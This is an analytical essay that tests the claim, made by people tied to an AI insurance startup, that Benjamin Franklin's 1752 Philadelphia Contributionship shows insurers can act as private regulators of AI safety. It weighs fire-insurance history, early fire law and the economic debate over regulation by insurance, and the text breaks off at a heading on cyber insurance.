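# Franklin's Philadelphia Contributionship and the case for insurers as private regulators of AI safety

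## How the Contributionship worked and why AI insurers cite it

The Philadelphia Contributionship for the Insurance of Houses from Loss by Fire is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, who share its losses and gains. Benjamin Franklin and other leading Philadelphians founded it in 1752, and it has operated continuously for longer than any other fire insurer in North America. In its early years it sent a master builder to inspect each house before agreeing to cover it, and it charged more for dangerous houses.

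People who want to insure artificial intelligence now cite the Contributionship as a precedent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents (systems that act without constant human oversight), made its case in a July 2025 essay, "Underwriting Superintelligence". In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece for the publication Transformer, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurance can do for AI what it did for Philadelphia's houses. The comparison depends a good deal on how the Contributionship handled underwriting, the work of deciding whether to insure a risk, on what conditions and at what price.

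### From fire brigade to insurer

Philadelphians organised against fire long before anyone in the city sold insurance. In 1730 a fire on Fishbourn's wharf burned all the stores there, then crossed the street and destroyed three houses. *Insurance*, part of an online tour of the historic city, puts the damage at several thousand pounds. Franklin used his newspaper, the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, to call for clubs of men who would bring an engine to fires, and in 1736 he and others formed the Union Fire Company, the city's first volunteer brigade. Members owed help to one another's households, and the last rule in Founders Online's *Articles of the Union Fire Company* extended the same help at fires to a dead member's widow, provided she kept up the buckets and bags.

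By 1752 Philadelphia had eight fire companies. Fire companies there began before fire insurers did, and they answered any fire in their area whether or not the owner had insurance (PhillyHistory, *Fires, Fights and Benjamin Franklin*, 2007). In England, insurers founded the fire brigades, which protected only the insurers' own customers.

A brigade could save part of a house but could not pay to rebuild it. The Union's members drew up a plan to insure houses but dropped it in 1751 because so small a group could not raise enough capital, according to Timothy Potero's *Philadelphia Contributionship* in the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia. The colonies' one earlier attempt, a mutual in Charleston, South Carolina, called the Friendly Society, was only five years old when the great fire of 1740 overwhelmed it. Insurers call losses correlated when many policyholders suffer them at once, and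 pooling gives little protection against such losses. A few hundred owners can easily share the cost of one burnt house, but when a fire destroys a whole district, the owners who should be paying are making claims themselves.

Franklin and the silversmith Philip Syng sought more members from the other fire companies, and seventy-five citizens signed up in the first months of 1752. They copied the Amicable Contributors, a London mutual founded in 1696. The Insurance Museum's *Coffee Houses* relates that it started in a coffee house and that Londoners came to call it the Hand-in-Hand after the design of its fire mark. Library cataloguers name Franklin as the drafter of the Philadelphia company's founding rules, *The deed of settlement of the society for insuring of houses*, though another tradition credits John Smith, its first treasurer. The subscribers elected twelve directors on 13 April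 1752 and agreed to be "equal Sharers in the losses as well as the gains".

### One house, from application to fire mark

A Philadelphian who wanted to insure a brick house that summer first took ten shillings of "earnest money" to the company's clerk. According to *Surveying the Present*, the Philadelphia Contributionship's history of its inspectors, this paid for the policy, the fire mark and presumably the inspection. The house had to be within ten miles of the centre of the city. If it was two miles or more from the office, the owner also paid for the inspector's journey.

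The clerk passed the owner's name to one of two surveyors, Joseph Fox and Samuel Rhoads. Both were board members and master builders who at some point presided over the Carpenters' Company, the local builders' guild. For two shillings and sixpence, the surveyor visited the house and wrote a report, which the company called a survey. He recorded the owner and any tenant, the location, the dimensions, the number of storeys, the materials, and the thickness of the party walls, which a house shares with its neighbours. He also noted whether the roof had a trap door and railings, which let people get out onto a burning roof and work there without falling off.

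The company also charged more for houses containing certain shops, including chemists' shops and malthouses, and turned away some apothecaries and brewers. From the beginning, its surveyors reported faults in construction and recommended changes, according to the catalogue entry for the Historical Society of Pennsylvania's *Philadelphia Contributionship for the Insurance of Houses from Loss by Fire records*.

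The directors then discussed the survey at their monthly meeting and voted on whether to insure the house, for how much and at what rate. Brick houses with nine-inch party walls and a door onto a railed roof got the best rates. Wooden houses with plastered wooden partitions had the highest rates until the company stopped insuring them. The company's historians give this ranking but not the rates themselves, so it is unclear whether an owner would have saved enough to make cutting a trap door worthwhile.

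The directors had other tools besides price. They refused to insure a Mrs Lydia Biddle because an unlawful wooden bakehouse adjoined her home, according to the second page of *Insurance*. In 1768 they told the clerk not to order a survey of any house outside the city until its owner had put iron rails on the roof and made a trap door. That rule is the clearest early case of the company making a safety measure a condition of cover. An insurer can also accept a house but not cover a particular cause of loss, using a clause called an exclusion.

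If the vote went in the owner's favor, the owner paid a deposit and was insured for seven years. Unlike a modern insurer, which keeps the premium, the Contributionship returned the deposit at the end of the term, less the member's share of fire losses and office expenses. In the meantime, it lent the money out on mortgages at 6 percent. The directors approved the first policy on 2 June 1752, to take effect on 26 June, according to the Philadelphia Contributionship's *Timeline*. SNAC's *Philadelphia Contributionship for the Insurance of Houses from Loss by Fire*, an archival catalogue entry, records that the business began with two houses on King Street owned by John Smith, the treasurer.

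The last step was to put a fire mark, a shield with four hands clasping one another's wrists, on the front of the house. The company ordered marks in its first weeks, but the directors didn't insist on them for every insured property until 1755, after a fire at Edward Shippen's house. Firemen could tell from a mark that the insurer might reward them for saving the building. PhillyHistory leaves open whether they worked harder when they saw one.

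The owner's policy was first-party insurance, which covers only the policyholder's own loss, so it paid nothing to the family next door if the fire spread. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose choices cause it an externality. Because the neighbor's loss is an externality, a house-owner has too little reason to pay for a thick party wall. An insurer that covers both houses pays for the damage to both, which gives it a reason neither owner has alone to care about the wall. That reason grows with the share of the street it insures.

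Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. The Contributionship wrote 143 policies in 1752. If they had all been of equal size, a member whose house burned down would have borne about 0.7 percent of the cost through his own deposit. The danger to life and the upheaval of a fire still gave most people enough reason to be careful, but the survey could do little about carelessness. Franklin had warned readers of the *Gazette* against carrying live coals from room to room on an open shovel, since a scrap might fall into a crack and smoulder until midnight. The builders who surveyed houses were unlikely to see such habits, even when they returned after some years or after alterations, because they were there to inspect the building.

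### The fire of 1753

The company had no fires in its first year. In 1753 a house on Water Street became the first insured property to burn, and Franklin reported in the *Gazette* that the damage would be repaired at once and at no cost to the owner. The company normally paid the full value of the policy for a total loss. For a partial loss, it either offered the owner the estimated cost of repairs or hired someone to do them. The surveyors on its board were builders, so they could tell whether a carpenter's bill was fair.

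The repairs cost £154. *Insurance*, which draws on Nicholas Wainwright's 1952 history of the company, reports that this was nearly a third of the society's assets and that each member lost five shillings and threepence for every pound of deposit. These figures are hard to reconcile. Five shillings and threepence was 63 of the 240 pence in a pound, or 26.25 percent. Raising £154 at that rate would have required about £587 in deposits (154 ÷ 0.2625), but if £154 was nearly a third of the assets, the assets were below £500.

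Both figures could be right if the company had already spent some of the deposits. Its clerk's salary alone was £40 a year, and a year or two of that would explain much of the difference. This is a guess, and it is just as possible that someone got a figure wrong when repeating it.

The charge was noticeable for an ordinary member. If the £587 was spread over 143 policies, the average deposit was a little over £4, and a member with £4 in the fund would have lost 21 shillings of it to a stranger's fire. (The company had probably written more policies by then, in which case the average was smaller.) Members therefore had a financial interest in the condition of one another's chimneys, and the directors who voted on each new house were members themselves. In 1763 the company began pooling the interest on its investments in a common account, which it used to pay losses and expenses. This protected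 the deposits, but it must also have given members less reason to worry about a neighbour's fire.

The Water Street fire also shows how easily the young company could have failed, as Charleston's insurer had. One damaged house used up a quarter of the deposits, or a third of the assets. Four such fires in a year would have cost £616, more than the members had put in. The wharf fire of 1730 did several thousand pounds of damage, and another like it could have ruined the company if it had insured even a fair part of the property. Choosing houses carefully helped the Contributionship survive at least as much as it served the city.

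### The argument for AI

The people who draw the lesson for AI have a commercial interest in it. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder and chief executive, was an early product hire at Anthropic. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani led insurance work as a partner at McKinsey and was then chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The third founder, Brandon Wang, had earlier started a consumer underwriting business. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that the company launched with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and that Kvist expected insurance for AI agents to be a $500 billion market by 2030. Cristian Trout, the lead author of the Transformer article, is an AI policy researcher who was consulting for AIUC when it appeared, and the article discloses its three authors' ties to the company.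 Those ties do not make the argument wrong, but most AI readers get their account of Philadelphia from people who sell the modern equivalent, so it deserves the same checking as sales material.

Their case has three premises:

1. The Contributionship made Philadelphia safer by setting standards.
2. It did so because an insurer that pays for losses has both a reason and the means to reduce them.
3. AI risk is like fire risk in the ways that matter.

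If all three hold, insurers can be expected to set and enforce safety standards for AI as well. Regulation by insurance is the general idea that insurers act as private regulators when they inspect and price risks and set conditions of cover.

Trout and colleagues describe a fast-growing city of tightly packed wooden houses, whose owners could not judge their own fire risk and did not bear the full cost when a fire spread. They write that the Contributionship "incentivized brick construction, spread fire-prevention practices, and improved firefighter equipment", and that Franklin solved the city's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives". The company certainly had standards and applied them to the houses it was asked to insure. But the larger claim about the city needs evidence that owners built differently because of the company, and that fires did less damage as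 a result. The market and the law were also less separate than the quotation suggests, since the objection to Mrs Biddle's bakehouse was that it was unlawful.

To support the premise about incentives, Trout and colleagues argue that insurers profit by measuring risk accurately and managing it, and so they write standards, pay for safety research and run audits that feed into prices. They point to later cases in electrical and car safety. Much of the Contributionship's procedure fits this argument, especially the rule about rails and trap doors. But the directors could also protect the fund by refusing a house, and a refusal makes a house safer only if the owner then changes it to get cover. Mrs Biddle could have pulled down her bakehouse, or kept it and gone without insurance. An insurer wants to limit the losses it pays for, and this matches the public's interest only where the insurer covers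 much of the harm and finds prevention cheaper than turning the customer away.

The authors apply the lesson to AI by arguing that the technology "is now where electricity and cars were when they first appeared". Businesses will not adopt AI products they cannot trust, so sellers need a way to show that theirs are safe, and an insurance policy is one. A small vendor may need insurance to win a contract with a large company, and to get it the vendor must adopt the safeguards the insurer requires. Their example is Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to protect customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools, which OpenAI, Adobe and others matched within months. This is decent evidence that customers value a guarantee, but weaker evidence about insurers, because Microsoft was guaranteeing its own product and no outside underwriter had inspected it.

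The policies also cover different losses. The Contributionship paid owners for damage to their own houses, while AIUC's policies, as Goldman describes them, cover harm caused by AI agents, such as leaks of customers' personal data. Much of this is liability insurance, which covers what a policyholder legally owes to others. After a fire, a homeowner knows that there has been a loss and roughly what repairs will cost. A liability insurer pays only if someone can show that the policyholder owes them money, so it has a financial reason to prevent only the harms for which its customers are legally liable.

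Another difficulty, which Trout and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody yet has good models of the risks from the most advanced AI systems. They write that insurers who cannot model a technology's risks "can't effectively incentivize good behavior". AIUC is among the companies trying to build such models. Fox and Rhoads had less need for one because they had spent their working lives building the kind of houses they inspected, and they could measure a party wall with a ruler.

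## Did the Contributionship make Philadelphia safer?

AIUC's essay "Underwriting Superintelligence" says the insurer's founders "created volunteer fire departments" and set the first building safety standards. Kvist told a similar story in the Cosmos Institute interview *What Will You Build For*. He said that Philadelphia "kept burning down", that Franklin started an insurance company, and that building codes and formal fire inspection grew out of it.

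Some of the same men founded the Union Fire Company and the insurer, but the Union was sixteen years older, so the fire brigades cannot have been an effect of insurance. This matters because Franklin credited the brigades with the city's good fire record. In *Franklin's Autobiography*, writing more than fifty years after the Union began, he claimed that the city had never since lost more than one or two houses at a time. He attributed this to the engines, ladders and hooks that the companies had bought with members' fines. The passage does not mention the insurer, which he had also helped to found. "Never" may be an exaggeration, since Franklin was an old man describing a favourite project and had spent long periods abroad. Even so, his account suggests that large fires were not frequent.

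The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also credits the volunteers, who were among the first in the country to experiment with new kinds of hose. In 1754 the insurer used the fines its directors paid for missing meetings to buy buckets for the city's watch houses. In 1806 it joined other insurers in donating to the fire companies, according to the Philadelphia Contributionship's timeline. This help gives some support to the claim by Trout and colleagues that the company improved firefighters' equipment. But the company also benefited from better firefighting. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia attributes the growth of its assets in the early nineteenth century partly to better equipment and a more reliable water supply.

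### Fire law before the insurer

Pennsylvania had fire laws half a century before it had a fire insurer. *An act for preventing accidents that may happen by fire*, dated 27 November 1700, covered Philadelphia and six other towns. The assembly passed another act with the same name in 1721 or 1722. A later law, which the Firearms Research Center reproduces, applied that act's penalties to anyone who fired a gun or sold fireworks in a town without the governor's licence. In 1725 *An Act For The Better Securing Of The City Of Philadelphia* set a fine of £10 per offence for keeping more than twelve pounds of gunpowder in any house or shop in the city or within two miles of it.

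Legislators elsewhere had also made rules about construction. In 1725 Parliament passed *An Act for the better regulating of buildings* for London, with the stated aim of preventing fires. In May 1750 Maryland's lower house approved a bill requiring certain leases to make tenants build chimneys of brick or stone. A fire in a wooden chimney would void the lease, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Proceedings and Acts of the General Assembly, 1748-1751*. Such a lease term is much like a condition in an insurance policy, and the bill came two years before the Contributionship wrote one.

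The Contributionship's inspections were not new either. The Hand-in-Hand, Sun, Union and Westminster fire offices were all sending surveyors to London houses by the 1710s or soon after, and the Contributionship's own historians trace its surveys to that custom.

The directors refused to insure Lydia Biddle because of an unlawful bakehouse. *Insurance* presents this as an example of a general practice of refusing houses that broke legal specifications. Enforcing a public rule this way could be valuable in a city with few officials, since the surveyor visited houses that no magistrate would have inspected and owners risked being refused insurance. But the insurer helped enforce regulation in this case, so it does not support the idea that the insurer replaced regulation.

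The company's own order of April 1768 required rails and a trap door on houses outside the city. The directors also told the clerk in that order not to send a surveyor until the applicant had paid the earnest money. Most of the land west of Seventh Street was still wilderness, and the company's historians connect the order with the trouble of long journeys, so the directors may have cared as much about avoiding wasted trips as about roofs. Still, an owner without rails had to put them up before applying, which is what advocates of insurance hope for. But the order covered only country houses, which were less likely to set fire to a neighbour's house than houses in a crowded street were.

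### Why Philadelphia was built of brick

In 1769 the company stopped insuring wooden buildings. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia argues that this encouraged brick construction and "changed the face of the city dramatically", as brick row houses replaced wooden buildings. This is the best support in the historical literature for the claim by Trout and colleagues about brick, but the dates are evidence against that claim.

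The Swedish naturalist Pehr Kalm landed in Philadelphia in September 1748, four years before the company existed and twenty-one before the ban. In *Travels into North America, Volume 1*, he described houses several storeys high, built of brick or stone. He explained that brick was more common because people made it just outside the town and fired it well. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Row Houses* is closer to Kalm's account than to the encyclopedia's own article on the insurer. *Row Houses* says that the first recorded row, built around 1691, was half-timbered, but that brick "quickly became the standard material". It cites English settlers' memory of the Great Fire of London in 1666 as a reason. Local clay and fear of fire therefore explain the use of brick without the influence of an insurer.

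Kalm was a visitor and probably noticed the handsome streets more than the back lots, where there were certainly some wooden buildings. The ban may have led some of the remaining builders to use brick, but the size of that effect depends on how many people wanted insurance.

At the start few did. LEARN Quebec's *Pehr Kalm, Swedish naturalist, during a visit of the 13 Colonies* gives 2,076 houses for 1749. The company's 143 policies of 1752 would come to about 7 percent of them, if each policy covered one house in the city. (The encyclopedia also mentions more than 1,700 "initial subscribers" on the company's founding scroll, but most of them must have signed in later years.)

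A surviving fire mark gives a rough idea of later growth. The marks carried policy numbers, and one from about 1775 is No. 1906, which implies about 83 policies a year since 1752. Policies ran for seven years, so about 580 would have been in force at once. That equals 28 percent of the houses of 1749 and a smaller share of the larger city of 1775. This estimate assumes that renewed policies got new numbers, and the share could have been much higher if they kept their old ones.

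The ban had the most force between 1769 and 1784, when, according to the Library Company of Philadelphia's *PEAES Guide*, the Contributionship was the only fire insurer in Philadelphia. The owner of a wooden house had no other insurer in the city to turn to, so anyone who was about to build and wanted a policy had good reason to choose brick.

Price alone was a weaker inducement, judging by a later competitor's rates. In 1799 the Insurance Company of North America's *Proposals* offered to insure buildings at a distance from Philadelphia for about half a percent of the insured sum a year, and seldom more than one percent for especially hazardous ones. On a house insured for $1,000, qualifying for the lower rate saved the owner about $5 a year. That might eventually pay for a trap door, but it would rarely have decided whether an owner built in wood or brick.

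Walls and roofs are a more promising place to look for the insurer's influence. Kalm reported that Philadelphians roofed their houses with white cedar shingles, and that because cedar is so light, most people who built in brick or stone made their walls extremely thin. The Contributionship's preference for nine-inch party walls therefore went against local practice. A finding that party walls got thicker after 1752, and faster in insured houses, would be better evidence of the company's influence than the city's use of brick.

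Eighteen years after he helped found the company, Franklin still feared that a single fire could sweep Philadelphia. In a letter from London in June 1770, printed as *On the same Subject*, he wrote that the city had not yet suffered greatly by fire, but he feared that in dry, frosty and windy weather one might spread "far and wide over our cedar roofs". He admired the houses of Paris, with their slate or tile roofs, stone walls and tiled floors, and hoped that his correspondent would promote safer building at home. The correspondent was probably Samuel Rhoads, the company's former surveyor, since a collected edition of Franklin's works lists a letter to Rhoads that year. Yet the company's historians do not list a roof's material among the details its early surveyors recorded.

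### The quarrel over trees

The company's most disputed standard concerned trees. After a burning shade tree set fire to a member's house, the Contributionship decided to stop insuring houses with trees near them. The directors did this because a tree could feed a fire and firemen had trouble getting their hoses around it. According to the encyclopedia, the equipment of the day also could not reach above one storey.

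The Historical Society of Pennsylvania's *Mutual Assurance Company (Green Tree) records* dates the by-law to 1781, while the Contributionship's timeline has policyholders voting against trees in 1784. Both may be right. Members who wanted to keep their trees asked the company to revoke the by-law, and the 1784 vote could be when that request failed.

On 8 July 1784, sixty-one men met at a coffee house and agreed to found a rival, the Mutual Assurance Company, which became known as the Green Tree. It insured houses with trees for an additional premium. Trees were one grievance, but the Library Company of Philadelphia notes that the founders also wanted to lend smaller amounts to more people than the Contributionship did.

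The new company grew slowly. It wrote sixty-four policies in its first year and only eleven in 1787, and it had no surplus until 1791, when it had $86. The Contributionship kept its ban until 1810, then charged an additional deposit for trees, much as its rival had done from the start. It dropped the deposit in 1823.

One reading is that competition weakened a safety standard, since an insurer that fears losing customers has a reason to relax its rules. A real fire had prompted the rule, and the members who disliked it set up an insurer with easier terms. The older company eventually matched those terms and then went further, until it charged policyholders nothing extra for a tree.

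The other reading is that the rule was too strict and competition corrected it. The Green Tree had no fire losses in its first seven years, which fits this reading, but the company was small. A cautious estimate from the numbers of new policies is that it insured about 600 house-years in that time (one house insured for one year is one house-year). If one house in 200 burned each year, the chance of seeing no fires in 600 house-years would still be about 5 percent. The record therefore makes a high risk unlikely, but it doesn't show that trees were harmless, especially as not every insured house had one.

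Better hoses complicate both readings. If firemen could reach an upper storey past a tree by 1810, the old rule had lost much of its purpose, and the directors would have had good reason to drop it even without a rival. The correction story still seems a little stronger, at least for the move from a ban to a charge, because a charge lets an owner who values the shade pay for the extra danger, provided the insurer sets the price roughly right. The later decision to stop charging is harder to defend without loss figures.

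The episode also weakens the case that an insurer's standards change what people do. Sixty-one men founded another insurance company rather than choose between their trees and their insurance. Some owners may have cut down their trees to keep their policies, but the number is unknown.

### The petition of 1795

Trout and colleagues credit Franklin's success to market incentives rather than regulation, but Franklin had wanted regulation. In a 1735 letter to the *Gazette*, he proposed banning hearths that were too shallow and wooden mouldings beside fireplaces. He also wanted the city to license chimney sweeps and fine them for any chimney that caught fire within fifteen days of a cleaning, as the legal blog Property Insurance Coverage Law recounts.

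The company came to the same view about wood. In 1795, after refusing to insure wooden buildings for twenty-six years, it joined other insurers in petitioning the city to ban them in the most crowded districts. If the refusal had ended wooden construction, the insurers would have had little reason to ask for a law.

They had good reason to want one. Refusing insurance affected only people who applied for it, and an uninsured wooden stable could burn down the insured brick house next door. The company could refuse to insure the brick house too, but it would then lose a customer without removing the stable.

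On 18 April 1795 the state legislature gave the city power to ban new wooden houses, shops, warehouses, stores, carriage houses and stables east of Tenth Street. It is not certain whether the petition led to the act. The city passed an ordinance and prosecuted a man named Duquet under it. The defence argued that a city could only impose money penalties, not bring a criminal indictment. In December 1799 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld both the ordinance and the act in *Respublica v. Duquet*. The city could now try people who built in wood in the same court that tried thieves. No insurer had a comparable sanction, or any sanction against people who did not want a policy.

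The insurers still mattered, because they knew what burned, had money at stake, and organised. A Carnegie Endowment report (2025) discusses insurers' effect on fire risk under the heading of advocacy for legal reforms, and the petition of 1795 is an early example of such advocacy. An insurer that lobbies for a good law may do more for safety than one that adjusts its premiums. But lobbying is a different precedent from the one that Trout and colleagues draw.

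### The fires of 1839 and 1850

Philadelphia never had a fire like London's in 1666 or Chicago's in 1871, which destroyed many thousands of buildings. Admirers of Franklin's institutions often point this out, but it is a generous test of the city's safety. In 1839 a fire at Front and Water Streets destroyed 52 buildings and killed two members of the Good Will Fire Company. In 1850 another destroyed 354 buildings between the Delaware River and Second Street, equal to about a sixth of the houses in the whole city in 1749. By then, Franklin's boast that fires took only one or two houses at a time was long out of date.

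We can't tell from these fires how much the Contributionship achieved. Philadelphia might have burned far worse without it, but a city can also avoid a great fire for a century because of wide streets, brick buildings or luck. Kalm measured most of the main streets at fifty feet across and Market Street at nearly a hundred, and that width must have helped stop flames from crossing.

The insurers withstood the fires financially. In 1850 fifty-eight Green Tree policyholders claimed $95,000, less than a quarter of the company's surplus of $414,542, and the company paid promptly. The Contributionship also met large claims after both fires, which the encyclopedia credits to its conservative underwriting. By 1850 careful selection of properties had produced insurers that could survive the loss of a district, but it had not stopped fires from destroying whole districts.

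### Safer houses or safer customers

Much of the Contributionship's work was choosing which buildings to insure, which improves an insurer's own record but not necessarily the city's. The wooden houses it stopped insuring remained in the city. After 1839 it required surveyors to describe the adjoining building, which helped the directors judge a risk but did not make that building safer. After the great fires in Baltimore in 1904 and San Francisco in 1906, the company insured fewer buildings in dense neighbourhoods and raised its rates. This was a sensible way to protect its members' money, but it did not make those neighbourhoods less likely to burn.

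Some owners probably improved their houses to get insurance, by adding the rails and trap doors of 1768 or by following the surveyors' recommendations. To show this, a historian would need to find houses that changed between surveys in ways the company had asked for. It would also help to compare fires in insured houses with fires in similar uninsured ones, and to compare the number of new brick houses before and after 1769 with the numbers in a town that had no insurer.

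Some of this work looks feasible. From 1768 the surveyors copied every survey into a book, and the Library Company of Philadelphia's guide lists surveys of uninsured buildings among the Contributionship's papers. John C. Evans, the surveyor from 1810 to 1850, was paid $6 for a survey that led to a policy and $3 for one that did not, so he kept careful track of which was which. He used red ink to show that the company had accepted a house he had surveyed earlier. A long gap between the survey and the red entry may mean that the owner was putting in a trap door.

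## When insurers reduce risk and when they do not

Beyond the Philadelphia case, advocates of insurance claim more generally that an insurer that pays for losses has both a reason and the means to prevent them. Much of the economic literature assumes instead that insurance makes accidents more common, because insured people take less care (moral hazard). On that view, an insurer's inspections may only undo some of the harm that its own policies cause.

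### What counts as regulation

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes three benefits of insurance that are easy to confuse. An insurer spreads risk so that a fire does not ruin the owner, which makes people better off even if just as many houses burn. An insurer may also sell expertise. A company with no safety engineers may buy a policy partly for the inspections and claims handling that come with it, though it could hire a consultant instead.

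Regulation by insurance requires more than either of these. Insured people must take more care than they would if only the market, the law and self-interest influenced them. Trout calls this a net regulatory effect, meaning that insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. An insurer could persuade half its customers to fit smoke alarms and still have no net effect, if just as many would have fitted them without a policy.

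### The case for insurers

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the best-known case that insurers can regulate safety. It compares insurers, which lose money when they misjudge a risk, with government regulators and courts. Regulators do not earn more for better results and often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate, and courts learn only what the parties to a case choose to present.

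A condensed version for the Cato Institute explains why an insurer would prevent losses as well as predict them. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for every covered loss that does not happen. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. An insurer can also put a price on a precaution and let customers decide whether it is worth the expense, whereas a law usually requires the same precaution of everyone.

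One example is LoJack, a transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so the buyer pays the full price but gets only part of the benefit. Insurers often gave a 20 percent discount to owners who installed one. An insurer with many customers in a city gains when fewer cars are stolen, including cars without a transmitter.

Ben-Shahar and Logue do not claim that insurers always do better than governments, and write that "the profit motive is not a panacea". Sharkey (2012) reviewed their work favourably in *Insurance as Safety Regulator* but noted that some of their claims had not yet been tested empirically.

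### A fire wall between neighbours

An example shows when an insurer gains from protecting people other than its customer. Suppose a fire wall costs 30 to build and would reduce the owner's expected fire losses by 20 and the neighbours' by 25. The wall would save the street 45, but an uninsured owner would not build it, because the owner would spend 30 to save 20.

Now suppose the owner buys full insurance at a premium that ignores the wall. Building it would save him nothing, so the shortfall grows from 10 to 30, an effect called moral hazard. If the insurer inspects the house and takes 20 off the premium for a wall, the shortfall returns to 10, the same as without insurance.

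The insurer can find that last 10 only in what it saves on the neighbours' claims. If it covers a share *s* of the neighbours' risk, the wall saves it 20 + 25*s* altogether. Paying for the wall is worthwhile when

20 + 25*s* > 30, or *s* > 0.4.

An insurer with many rivals will rarely reach 40 percent. If ten equal insurers cover the street, each has a tenth of the neighbours' risk. A wall would save the owner's insurer 22.5, so the insurer would lose 7.5 by paying for it. With three equal insurers, the saving would be about 28.3, which is still too little. With two, it would be 32.5, enough for the insurer to pay for the wall. A monopolist would save the full 45. In practice the threshold is probably higher than 40 percent, because the owner may switch to a rival after the wall is up, and the rival would then benefit from the lower claims without having paid for the wall.

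Uninsured neighbours have the same effect as rivals. With these invented costs, even the Contributionship's estimated 28 percent of the city's houses in 1775 would not have justified paying for the wall, unless its customers lived close together. If a law requires the wall, the owner must pay the 30 and every insurer on the street benefits, however small its share. That may be one reason the city's insurers petitioned for a ban on wooden buildings in 1795.

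### The case against, and Trout's answer

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, the leading sceptics, accept that insurers inspect property and set conditions, but they object to calling this regulation. In terms of the example, they think insurers are mostly doing damage control by restoring the 20 that their own policies took away. Trout reports that they similarly regard a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer still pays, as an absence of insurance rather than a way of making insurance safer.

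They argue that insurers seldom go further largely because of competition, since a rival can win over a customer whom the first insurer paid to make safer, as with the fire wall. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that customers may resent an insurer's safety rules and that insurers can be sued over the safety advice they give.

Trout accepts much of this, but uses his model to try to show where the sceptics are wrong. In the model, insurers can help only if people would take too little care without insurance, as in the fire-wall example, where the neighbours' 25 goes uncounted.

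Another such case is a judgment-proof company, one that could not pay for all the harm it might do. If it has $10 million in assets and could cause $100 million of damage, it can lose only a tenth of that amount. A premium based on the full $100 million would make it pay for the rest in advance. But the company has little reason to buy that much cover, so a government would have to require it. Trout also points to managers who expect to leave before a rare disaster, and to firms that avoid safety research because competitors would copy the results.

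Trout expects insurers to add little where a product injures the people who buy it, because customers already punish sellers of dangerous goods. He sees more promise in rare disasters that harm outsiders, provided insurers think prevention is worth the effort. Industry insiders told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Specialist insurers and those with few competitors also tend to do better at reducing risk. But almost all insurers fail to reduce risk when claims come long after the harmful conduct. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when a higher premium could no longer change what their employers had done.

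Trout reports that nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals, whose owners gain directly from preventing losses and can put pressure on one another. As a specialist mutual, the Contributionship had about the best form his theory allows, but it insured too small a share of the city and, after 1784, had a rival in the Green Tree.

### The other precedents

The second historical example in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026), after Philadelphia, is electricity, where property insurers paid for equipment standards and certification. Advocates usually have in mind Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation that American fire insurers backed in the 1890s. A shared laboratory is a sensible answer to the fire-wall problem, because insurers too small to profit from research alone can split its cost. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that builders, courts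 and lawmakers adopted many of the industry's fire standards. The insurers' work was plainly useful, but neither account compares electrical fires in places that did and did not adopt the standards, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. It tests cars and publishes crash ratings, and the industry also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout credits this work with contributing to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The institute could not have contributed to any decline before 1959, and better roads, seat-belt laws and emergency medicine also contributed to the later improvement. A 2022 study by Matthew Brumbelow, which Trout cites, provides narrower but more persuasive evidence. It found that the institute's headlight ratings correlate with cars' crash rates at night. The ratings therefore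 seem to measure a real difference in safety, though the correlation alone does not show how many manufacturers improved their lights because of them.

The law played a larger part in workers' compensation. In the 1910s American states began making employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates fell by 50 percent between 1926 and 1945. But having to pay for injuries would have given employers a reason to prevent them even without insurers, and machinery also changed a good deal in those two decades.

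The best evidence that insurers themselves reduce risk comes from experience rating, in which an employer's premium rises or falls with its past claims. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that it made workplaces safer, especially in larger firms. A sceptic could reply that experience rating works by making employers bear the cost of their workers' injuries again, much as the insurer in the example gives back the 20.

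Nuclear power is the strongest of the four cases. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made insurance compulsory and committed the government to covering losses beyond the insurers' limits. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more to insure those it rates poorly. A mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. The institute once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings the utility's managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

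Serious safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold, which Trout says is "in no small part thanks to insurers". But federal regulators were watching the same plants throughout, and the threat to those two executives came partly from the regulator's involvement, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to insurers.

Trout also admires the insurers' forecasts, though forecasting accidents accurately does not prevent them. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000, a rate fifty times lower, and later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. Some of that gap may reflect caution rather than insight. As Trout notes, insurers charge extra for uncertain risks, so their premiums can imply more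 accidents than they expect.

### Cyber insurance

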